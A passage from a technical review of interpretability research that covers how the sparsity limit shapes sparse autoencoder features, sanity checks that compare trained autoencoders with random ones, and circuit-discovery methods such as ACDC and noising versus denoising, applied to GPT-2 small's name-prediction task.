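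Chanin and Garriga-Alonso turned this argument into a theorem for any number of perpendicular features. It assumes a limit of K active latents per input, an encoder and decoder that share weights, and no bias terms. If some inputs have more than K active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error L, because for some pair of features

dL/dε at ε = 0 is −2 P(A) E[mᵢmⱼ | A] < 0

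Here A is the event that latent i is active and latent j is off even though feature j is present, and mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of features i and j. A narrower theorem covers two features and one active latent. In its worked example, feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%. The correct dictionary has an error of 0.40, and tilting the first latent towards feature 2 reduces the error to 0.15. The absorbed code, with one latent for feature 1 and another for the pair, would reduce it to zero.

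The evidence for negative mixing is experimental, because the theorems don't predict it. Strengths are always positive, so the formula favours a positive component of feature j even when the two features are independent or rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that the sign reverses for anti-correlated features, but this doesn't follow from their formula. The theorems probably differ from the experiments because they omit bias terms. A bias can supply the average amount of a feature that the limit leaves out, and the remaining error then depends on whether the two features occur together more or less often than average.

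### Plots of sparsity against reconstruction

Researchers who propose a new SAE design usually plot its reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower error at each L0. In the toy model, the correct dictionary had a higher error than the trained SAEs at L0 values below 11. A training method that found the true features would therefore look worse than one that mixed them. This problem arises only below the true L0, but nobody knows the true L0 of a language model.

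Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same gap between good reconstruction and good latents on SynthSAEBench. Reconstruction scores can also hide large errors in real models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs trained on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations. Nearly all of that variance lay along one direction, and the SAEs failed to explain 33% of the variance outside it.

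### Starting too low or too high

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested whether an SAE can recover from a wrong L0. They started L0 at either 2 or 20, moved it steadily to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 training steps, and held it there for 5,000 more. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 ended with many latents still wrong.

Their explanation is that training at a low L0 rewards latents that mix features and settles in a local minimum that is hard to leave. Training at a high L0 creates no comparable pressure towards wrong latents. However, the SAE trained for only 5,000 steps at the correct L0, so longer training might have corrected the latents further.

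An L0 that is too high also causes mixing if it is never lowered. With an L0 of 18, the SAE learned many correct latents but also some mixtures. When more latents can be active than there are features present, many codes can reconstruct the same input, and reconstruction error alone doesn't favour the correct one. SAEs therefore need a limit on active latents. The damage at low L0 comes from setting that limit below the number of features the model uses.

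### Choosing L0 for a language model

Mixed latents tend to overlap because many of them contain the same features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measure the average similarity between the decoder's directions:

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

If two latents each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with f₀ and are otherwise unrelated, their similarity to each other is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Correct latents for perpendicular features would have a similarity of zero. In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0.

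The researchers then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. At layer 12, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and 250–300 for JumpReLU SAEs. At layer 5, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range, so they used the point just before c_dec rises sharply at low L0, which was again about 200. They recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low.

As a check, they used sparse probing, which trains a classifier on only the few latents that best predict a concept. Across more than 100 tasks, the scores peaked at about the same L0. But sparse probing may favour a high L0. In tests on artificial data, Chanin found that probing scores tracked how well the latents' directions matched the true features. The classifier sets its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that activates too often doesn't lower the score. In most autoencoder designs, the directions still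 matched well at high L0, but the latents became less accurate at detecting when their features were present. The best L0 for probing could therefore be higher than the best L0 for identifying which features are active.

There may also be no single L0 that is best for all latents. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that the limit was too high for some latents and too low for others. That may be why JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did better on sparse probing at high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs, which apply one threshold to all latents after training.

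Most of the public SAEs they surveyed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, have an L0 below 100. They conclude that the L0 of most SAEs in use is too low. The evidence is fairly good for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, but they tested only a few layers of two small language models. The best L0 also depends on the number of latents. In the 50-feature model, an SAE with only 25 latents did best near an L0 of 7.6 rather than 11. Raising L0 from below 100 to 200 would at least double the number of latents to read on each token.

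### Too few latents in total

When L0 is low, a feature may have its own latent, but the limit on active latents keeps it off. Hedging is a related problem that arises when an SAE is too narrow to have a latent for the feature.

Chanin and colleagues also tested SAEs with a single latent on two features that were not parent and child. When the features were independent, the latent learned one of them correctly, and the decoder's bias included the other at its average strength. When the features tended to occur together, the latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty but learned one correctly under a strong one. Mixing the features made the latent activate on more inputs, which increased the penalty, so here a stronger complexity penalty made the explanation more accurate. When the features tended to occur apart, the latent learned one feature plus a negative component of the other, which a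 stronger penalty didn't remove. With two latents, the SAE learned both features in each correlated case, so the errors were caused by having too few latents.

To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new one's. The shift was much larger in SAEs with about 4,000 latents or fewer, and was still above chance at 65,536. L0 affected the shift much less than SAE size did. In another test, they added one latent, which learned to detect stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new direction had been tracking "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to stylesheets.

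### Comparing trained SAEs with random ones

Even the right L0 and enough latents don't guarantee the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity with it above 0.8.

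When all the features were equally frequent, a BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, but a TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. The SAEs' width and L0 matched the data, and the features were independent and equally common, so none of these factors can explain the failures. Training can find these features, as it did with TopK, so the most likely cause is optimisation. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a fixed limit on the number of active latents for each input leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find.

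The task was also unusually crowded, with 20 features active in only 100 dimensions. Each active feature typically receives combined interference from the others of about 0.4 times its own strength. In the earlier toy model, where the BatchTopK SAE learned all 50 features, the feature directions were perpendicular and so did not interfere.

In a second setting, the most common features occurred about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other designs recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Frequency explains which features the SAEs missed, since a feature that appears once in 300,000 inputs barely affects the average reconstruction error. But it can't explain why TopK recovered more than the other designs, because they all trained on the same kind of data.

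For a language model, there is no list of true features to compare against. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared trained SAEs with versions in which some parts stayed random. One version fixed the decoder's directions at random values, another fixed the encoder's, and a third let each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity with its random start stayed at 0.8 or more. They also tested causal editing, which tries to change one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 160:

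| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. That is right for one-latent probing, where a random decoder scored close to the trained one. Their broader claim that the random versions match trained SAEs is too strong, because no single version did so on every test. In their 30 comparisons of this kind, the fully trained SAE was significantly better on variance explained in all 30, on one-latent probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20.

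The version that did best on causal editing is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that point, which is about the similarity between latent 6510 and the probe for words starting with S. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which lowers that maximum to 0.31, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68. The result at 0.95 is better evidence that the test is too easy.

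### Is there a true set of features?

The experiments with artificial data assume that a true set of features exists, but a language model may not have one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved that such a set is unique if every activation is an exact weighted sum of at most K features, the features' directions are distinct enough to tell apart, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these conditions, no other dictionary of the same size can describe all the activations with at most K features at a time, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least 2K.

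They also proved that a dictionary with too few latents recovers the most common features first, if it has the right sparsity and its error is close to the lowest possible. A narrow SAE should therefore favour frequent features, although the proof doesn't show that training will get close enough to the lowest error. The bias is harder to justify in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, where the SAEs had as many latents as there were features.

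To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. These matches could be shared mistakes, because SAEs trained on the same data can mix the same correlated features. But SAEs trained on different datasets still shared 26–59% of their directions, so shared mistakes are less likely to explain all the matches.

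One of their results supports the argument against a low L0. A latent for text beginning with "a" became less accurate as the SAE grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The larger SAEs also had a higher L0. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs the same L0 as the largest, the dip in accuracy disappeared, so the tight limit on active latents was probably its main cause.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents had a strict match after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the full SAE. Some of the disagreement between SAEs may therefore come from too little data rather than from the lack of a true set of features.

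In GPT-2, the latents that mattered most to the model's predictions were the least reproducible. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on average, 47 of the 50 most important had no match in another training run. A TopK SAE can rebuild a single dominant direction from many different sets of latents, and its limit on active latents doesn't favour any one set. Adding an extra complexity penalty, on the size of the activations, raised the share of important latents with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in the number of active latents (L0) or reconstruction. But 73% of those latents still partly overlapped with the dominant direction, so a match between runs doesn't show that a latent represents a separate feature.

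## Pruning a name-prediction circuit in GPT-2 small

A list of latents describes what a model may represent at one point in its computation, but not how its parts work together to produce an answer. To explain that, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they credit with producing one behaviour. Most search methods remove every part that seems to make no difference to that behaviour, which can include backups for other parts.

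In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

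### The 26-head circuit

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking at each step for the heads that influenced the ones they had already found. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes. The main classes carry out a simple procedure:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this signal to steer later heads away from "John".
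3. Three name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Previous token heads and induction heads provide another way to detect the repeated name. Two negative name movers work against the rest of the circuit by lowering the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging reduces the model's loss when it is wrong.

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three known ones together. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers gave the name "backup name movers" to the eight heads with the largest effect after this ablation, though the cut-off was arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, while the others attend partly or mostly to "John". The researchers suggest that the backups may result from dropout, a training technique that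 randomly switches off parts of a network.

The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, the layers that alternate with attention. MLPs are part of the mechanism, since the model could not do the task when the researchers ablated every MLP after the first. They are missing because the researchers had chosen to study only attention heads, not because a penalty removed them.

### How the circuit scored

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when everything outside circuit C is ablated, and let M be the full model. Wang and colleagues used two measures of error:

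faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

incompleteness = |F(M without K) − F(C without K)|

where K is any set of heads in the circuit. The faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference. Incompleteness was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search that built K one head at a time to make the score as large as possible found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09. The circuit and the model can therefore respond very differently to the same ablation.

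Their third criterion, minimality, requires every head to make a difference after some set of other heads has been removed. Backup heads can meet this condition, but a plain size penalty would exclude them. Every head in the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

The researchers also tested a circuit of about half the size, with no backup or negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so it would score better on any measure that adds a size penalty to this gap, even if the penalty were zero. The penalty therefore can't be the only problem. The gap compares averages, in which errors can cancel. Negative heads lower the logit difference, so leaving them out may offset the effect of other omissions. Ablating whole classes of heads showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, because the full model did much better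 than the circuit after losing the same heads.

An incomplete circuit can still make useful predictions. This circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated "Mary", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about "John" had no such effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

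### Pruning automatically

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for circuits. It treats the model as a graph whose edges carry the output of one component to a later one. Each ordinary sentence is paired with a corrupted version, such as one with three different names, that gives no reason to prefer either candidate name.

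1. Start with the full graph, H, and visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
2. At each component, take one incoming edge and replace the activation it carries with the activation from the corrupted sentence. Call the new graph H′.
3. Measure how much further the output has moved from the full model's output, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
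4. Remove the edge permanently if KL(M‖H′) − KL(M‖H) < τ, and otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for every remaining edge.

The threshold τ (tau) acts as a penalty per edge, because the rule in step 4 allows ACDC to remove an edge exactly when doing so lowers the total of KL divergence + τ × number of edges. ACDC tests one edge at a time and never restores a removed edge, so it may not find the graph with the lowest total.

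One of ACDC's successes was on a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number greater than 17. Other researchers had already mapped the circuit for this task by hand. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-made circuit, and ACDC found all five of that circuit's component types. As Conmy and colleagues coded it, the hand-made circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC dropped most of them. But their version connects every member of one group to every member of the next, and some of those edges may do nothing.

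That run used the model's preference for valid years as its metric instead of KL divergence. Over the full range of thresholds, this metric separated the circuit's edges from the rest much less accurately, scoring 0.46 compared with 0.85 for KL divergence, where 1 is perfect. The result therefore depended on a well-chosen τ.

On the name task, with τ = 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads that were together sufficient for the task. All nine were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed. The negative name movers were missing, but they returned when Conmy and colleagues lowered τ to about 0.004, so the penalty had removed them. That run also kept 443 edges, including some from heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed. When ACDC maximised the logit difference instead, no threshold recovered the negative heads, because removing them improves that score.

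### Why pruning keeps half of an OR

Lowering τ doesn't help if two components can each do the same job. Conmy and colleagues note that a network can compute the OR of two binary signals x and y as

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

which is 0 when both signals are 0 and 1 otherwise. They built a small transformer with two heads feeding such a gate. ACDC kept only one head, because removing whichever it tested first made no difference.

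Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, extended this into a general account of what pruning misses. Their toy circuit has four inputs and three gates:

B₁ = A₁ AND A₂

B₂ = A₃ OR A₄

C = B₁ + B₂

Suppose all four inputs are 1 on an ordinary example and ablation sets an input to 0. The full circuit then gives C = 1 + 1 = 2. Removing A₁ or A₂ lowers C to 1, so both stay. Removing A₃ leaves C at 2, so a method that rewards faithfulness and small size drops it at any positive penalty. The pruned circuit then has to keep A₄ to produce the right output. Its predictions about ablations in the full model are:

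| Ablated in the full model | Actual C | C predicted by the pruned circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| A₁ | 1 | 1 |
| A₃ | 2 | 2 |
| A₄ | 2 | 1 |
| A₃ and A₄ | 1 | 1 |

The pruned circuit is right in four of the five cases. But it wrongly predicts that ablating A₄ would halve the output, because it doesn't include A₃. It would be wrong in the same way on an ordinary input that turned off A₄ alone.

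Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if deleting it from the model breaks the behaviour. Combining this test with a size penalty causes the opposite omission. Deleting either input of an AND gate disables the gate, so the smallest complete circuit includes only one input. But it must include both inputs of an OR gate, because either can keep the gate on.

### Noising and denoising

ACDC is a noising method, because it starts from an ordinary run and inserts corrupted activations. Denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores the ordinary activations. In the toy circuit, a fully corrupted run has C = 0. Restoring A₃ or A₄ alone raises C to 1, so denoising detects both inputs of the OR gate. Restoring A₁ alone changes nothing because A₂ is still off. Chen and colleagues proved what each method recovers:

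| Gate | Noising recovers | Denoising recovers |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Every input | One input or none |
| OR | One input or none | Every input |
| ADDER (a sum, like C) | Every input | Every input |

In the "one or none" cases, ACDC recovers one input, and which one depends on the order of its search. Faster methods that estimate every edge's effect from gradients recover none, because they assess each edge with all the others in place.

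Chen and colleagues' remedy was to remove an edge only if the sum of its noising and denoising effects was below τ. They tested this with three search methods and three tasks on GPT-2 small, comparing circuits of equal size from 100 to 5,000 edges. Deleting circuits found this way damaged the model more than deleting circuits found by noising alone, so they were more complete. They also varied less between runs. On the name-prediction task, pairs of 1,000-edge ACDC circuits differed on average by about 22 fewer edges than pairs found by noising alone.

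Faithfulness was about the same for both, so a researcher who checked only faithfulness would have seen no reason to add denoising. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a practical advantage hard to show, and they describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

They also sorted the edges of the name circuit by gate type. Most OR gates received inputs from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. Most AND gates combined heads with different functions. The sorting is approximate because it compares a noising circuit with a denoising circuit, and a difference in their sizes can make an ADDER edge look like an AND or OR edge.

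### Looking for backups after removing the name movers

Self-repair is the name for cases where the rest of a model seems to make up for an ablated part. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proposed in July a way to find the components responsible. The researcher supplies a set S of main components, here the three name movers. For every other head u, the method compares the effect of ablating u before and after removing S:

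growth(u) = ‖z_S − z_(S and u)‖² − ‖z − z_u‖²

Here z is the list of output scores from the intact model, and the subscripts show what has been ablated. The squared length gives more weight to words to which the intact model assigns high probability. In the toy circuit, with A₄ as the main component, ablating A₃ has no effect while A₄ is intact but lowers C by 1 once A₄ is ablated, so the growth is 1.

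Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup can give the same result as an irrelevant component on every measurement of individual components in the intact model. When this happens, no threshold on those measurements could separate the two.

They tested whether the method ranked Wang and colleagues' eight backups above the other 133 candidate heads. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Ablating heads one at a time scored 0.60, the best method using only the intact model scored 0.67, and conditional co-ablation scored 0.94. To check whether general damage to the model could explain the 0.94, they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, and the score fell to about 0.40.

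They also tested whether the backups compensate for the loss of the name movers. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

Finally, they added the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups. They measured incompleteness only as the difference between how the circuit and the model responded to losing the name movers. Adding the heads reduced it from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. Choosing the heads with the largest effects after the removal, regardless of how much those effects had grown, reduced it to 0.18. Ablating those heads disrupted the model's predictions on unrelated text much more, so a low incompleteness score doesn't prove that a circuit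 contains the right heads.

The method can only complete a circuit whose main part is already known, and the evidence for it is weaker elsewhere. Growth correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Some circuits may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models represent whether something is alive. With each model's circuit removed, the same search found no substitute that worked nearly as well, though a backup could still be spread over many components.

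### Is it repair or opposition?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that apparent self-repair can come from a component that was already counteracting the ablated one. Suppose the name movers add 5 to the score for "Mary", and another head always subtracts a fifth of whatever they add, leaving a total of 4. Removing the name movers also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by 4 instead of 5. A researcher might attribute the difference of 1 to a backup head switching on, even though none did.

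Ablation compares only two states, which can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. They set s = 1 for the normal signal, 0 for none and −1 for the signal from the opposite case, and fitted a line to each downstream component's contribution:

E(s) = own + γs

A component with a negative γ (gamma) is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the signal weakens. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judging true and false statements, 68 of the 81 downstream directions tested had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 were counterweights. The lines also predicted intermediate values of s reasonably well, though smooth curves did better. The straight line is therefore an approximation, but the gradual response is evidence against a sudden switch.

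For the name task, they varied the signal from two of the three name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9 (layer 9, heads 6 and 9). Seven of the ten heads they could test in later layers followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The results for Wang and colleagues' backups, with one negative name mover for comparison, were:

| Head | Behaviour described by Wang and colleagues | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|
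| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Attends more to "John" | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Attends equally to both names | −0.084 |
| 11.9 | Attends equally to both names | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | −0.018 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | −0.012, not clearly different from 0 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | −0.004, not clearly different from 0 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | Not testable |
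| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | Not testable |

Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the altered name movers, so the change can't reach them.

The opposition account is convincing for head 10.7. Its slope is seven times the next largest, and Wang and colleagues had already noticed that its effect changed from negative to positive when they ablated the name movers. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) also ranked the interaction between the name movers and the negative heads first among the groups it tested. But the account has the least support for the backups that most resemble name movers, whose slopes are close to zero. With a different choice of reference runs, all ten testable heads followed the line. The experiment also left the third name mover free to respond, which may have kept some backups from contributing more.

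Gong and colleagues' results fit parts of both accounts. The backups were already contributing 0.57 before the ablation, so as a group they were not dormant. Holding them at their original outputs prevented some of the repair, but it would do so whether they had switched on after the ablation or had always responded to the name movers. Other experiments, in *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) and *ObserverBench* (2026), confirm that the backup group matters more once the name movers are gone, which also fits both accounts. The model probably combines strong opposition from head 10.7 with some real redundancy among the heads that copy names.

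If a missing head is a backup, the pruned circuit describes ordinary inputs correctly and fails only when the main path does. Lowering τ won't recover the head, so the researcher has to ablate the main path or use denoising. A counterweight head, which lowers the score for "Mary", is active on ordinary inputs too, so a circuit without it misdescribes how the model reaches its usual answer. ACDC can recover a counterweight if τ is low enough and the measure counts any departure from the model's output as an error. If the measure only improves when the score for "Mary" rises, ACDC will keep leaving the counterweight out.

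## Choosing between small circuits that reproduce the same behaviour

Adding a missing backup head makes a circuit more complete, but a second circuit built from mostly different connections might pass the same tests. To compare two circuits, researchers often measure their edge overlap, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

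Overlap ranges from 0, for circuits with no edge in common, to 1, for identical circuits. If a model performed a task through a single small mechanism, good circuits for that task should overlap heavily.

### Many circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that complete GPT-2's name-prediction task but have little in common. Their method learns which edges to keep by minimising

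loss = task error + λₛ × size + λ_c × incompleteness + λₒ × overlap with earlier circuits

and sets everything outside the circuit to zero. They found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both picked the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges.

Each circuit was also necessary in the usual sense, because the model's accuracy fell to about 46% without it, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Although either circuit can do the task alone, deleting one also removes the 96 edges they share, and the edges that remain may interfere with the other.

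Over 20 runs, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. When the researchers dropped the overlap term and varied only the random starting point, 6,560 edges appeared in at least one circuit and 20 appeared in every circuit. If the 20 circuits had been random sets of edges of the same size, there would almost certainly have been no edge common to all of them. By themselves, the 11 edges were also over 90% accurate.

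From those 11, Chen and colleagues extracted a circuit of three edges that was 86.7% accurate. It runs from the input through the first MLP to head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, and then to the output. With its other inputs set to zero, head 10.7 can't attend selectively, so it probably spreads its attention evenly and lowers the score for "John" more than the score for "Mary", because "John" appears twice. If so, this circuit gets the right answer without any of the heads that copy "Mary" in the intact model.

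Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so none was indispensable. When the researchers excluded all three from their search, they still found good circuits for each order of the names separately, but not for both orders together.

Some of this variety comes from the test, because a circuit checked only on which of two names scores higher can pass while getting everything else wrong. With a different search method, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.06 when the objective was the right name and 0.34 when it was to match the model's full output distribution. Chen and colleagues suspect, however, that the extra shared edges serve the model's general output rather than this task.

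They also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. There are more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,000 edges from 32,000. If the model's output is roughly a sum of contributions from its edges, many of those subsets will have nearly the same sum, and so will give the same answer whenever the right name wins by a clear margin. The proof assumes that the contributions add up this way, which is only approximately true of a transformer.

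In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive-or. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit inside it. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's internal steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

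Exclusive-or has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so a wrong circuit has few chances to fail. Some of the 85 circuits may also be smaller ones with useless parts attached, which a size penalty would remove. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a different explanation. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Language models learn far more tasks, so the counts from toy networks may not apply to them.

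A researcher who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Uniqueness matters more when a researcher uses a circuit to rule out other ways the model could reach its answer.

### When two circuits are the same size

With many circuits available, researchers need a score to choose between them, and they usually use faithfulness. In October, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this score picks the better of two circuits with the same number of edges. They ran each circuit by replacing the signals on all excluded connections with activations from other prompts, and gave it two scores:

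F = −(average KL divergence from the model's output), on 100 validation prompts

Q = share of answers that match the model's, on 100 new prompts

A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher Q has the lower F. For a task that asks for a year later than a given one, Q was instead the share of valid completions.

The researchers ran four discovery methods 30 times each on four tasks in small pretrained language models, and cut every circuit to the size of the published circuit for its task. They then compared circuits found by the same method for the same task:

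| Method | How it chooses edges | Pairs misranked | Average loss in Q when misranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimates each edge's effect from gradients | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | Uses a more reliable gradient estimate | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | Removes edges one at a time | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | Learns which edges to keep | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

A size penalty can't be responsible for these errors. If both circuits have K edges, and D₁ and D₂ are their distortions, the difference in total cost is

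(D₁ + λK) − (D₂ + λK) = D₁ − D₂

so the ranking is the same at every λ. Nor can the search be to blame, because it had already found the better circuit. Geng and colleagues also found misranking without any search, by swapping some edges of the published circuits for others. Between 4.4% and 7.8% of those pairs were misranked, depending on the task.

Many of the misranked pairs were nearly tied. Each circuit ran on the 100 new prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a point of Q is three answers out of 300. The researchers set no minimum gap, and chance differences between the two sets of prompts could explain some of the reversals. The two scores also measure different things, since KL divergence covers the whole output distribution and Q covers only the top answer. But in 333 of the 2,879 misrankings among the edited circuits, the gap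 was at least five points of Q, too large to dismiss as a tie.

Setting the excluded signals to zero when computing F made the ranking much worse. On the year task, the share of misranked pairs among edited circuits rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, with an average loss of 25.5 points. Q still used activations from other prompts, so the two scores measured the circuits under different conditions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already warned that small changes in the ablation method can greatly change a circuit's score. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two used the same procedure.

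### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and replacing those signals changes what the components compute. A circuit can therefore score highly because it works well with the replacements. A size limit contributes indirectly, since a circuit containing the whole model would leave no outside signals to replace. But the limit doesn't explain why one circuit ranks above another of equal size.

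To test the explanation, they chose 100 pairs that KL divergence had misranked on both sets of prompts, with a gap in Q of at least half a point. They restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections and left both circuits unchanged. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections, restoring between 5% and 80% of the components' excluded inputs. A selection counted only if it corrected the ranking on both the validation prompts and the new ones.

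This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% was enough, typically the inputs to a single component. This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking. It is less clear how specific the effect is, because a close pair has many chances to switch in 50 attempts. It would help to know how often the same search reverses correctly ranked pairs. The restored signals may also carry information that the circuit could not have computed itself, so Geng and colleagues present restoration as a diagnosis, not a better way to score circuits.

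Their definition of the better circuit has limits too because, as the researchers acknowledge, a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. Q does fall when a circuit is damaged. Replacing a tenth of the edges in the published name-prediction circuit lowered it from 99% to an average of 87%, and replacing three quarters lowered it to 48%. But in one of the small transformers they tested, which were built to contain a known mechanism, that mechanism matched 97.8% of the model's answers, while 30 circuits found by EAP-IG averaged 100%. Choosing by Q would therefore have favoured another circuit of the same size over the true mechanism.

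### How faithful is faithful enough?

Some researchers compare the size of circuits to decide which of two models works more simply. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found that the answer can depend on how faithful the circuits have to be. Elimadi continued training one copy of GPT-2 small with ordinary training and another with adversarial training, which includes inputs altered to increase the model's errors. Both copies got more than 99% of name-prediction prompts right.

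Elimadi ranked the edges by their estimated effect and kept adding the next most important ones until the circuit recovered a given share of the model's logit difference:

| Share recovered | Edges needed, ordinary training | Edges needed, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
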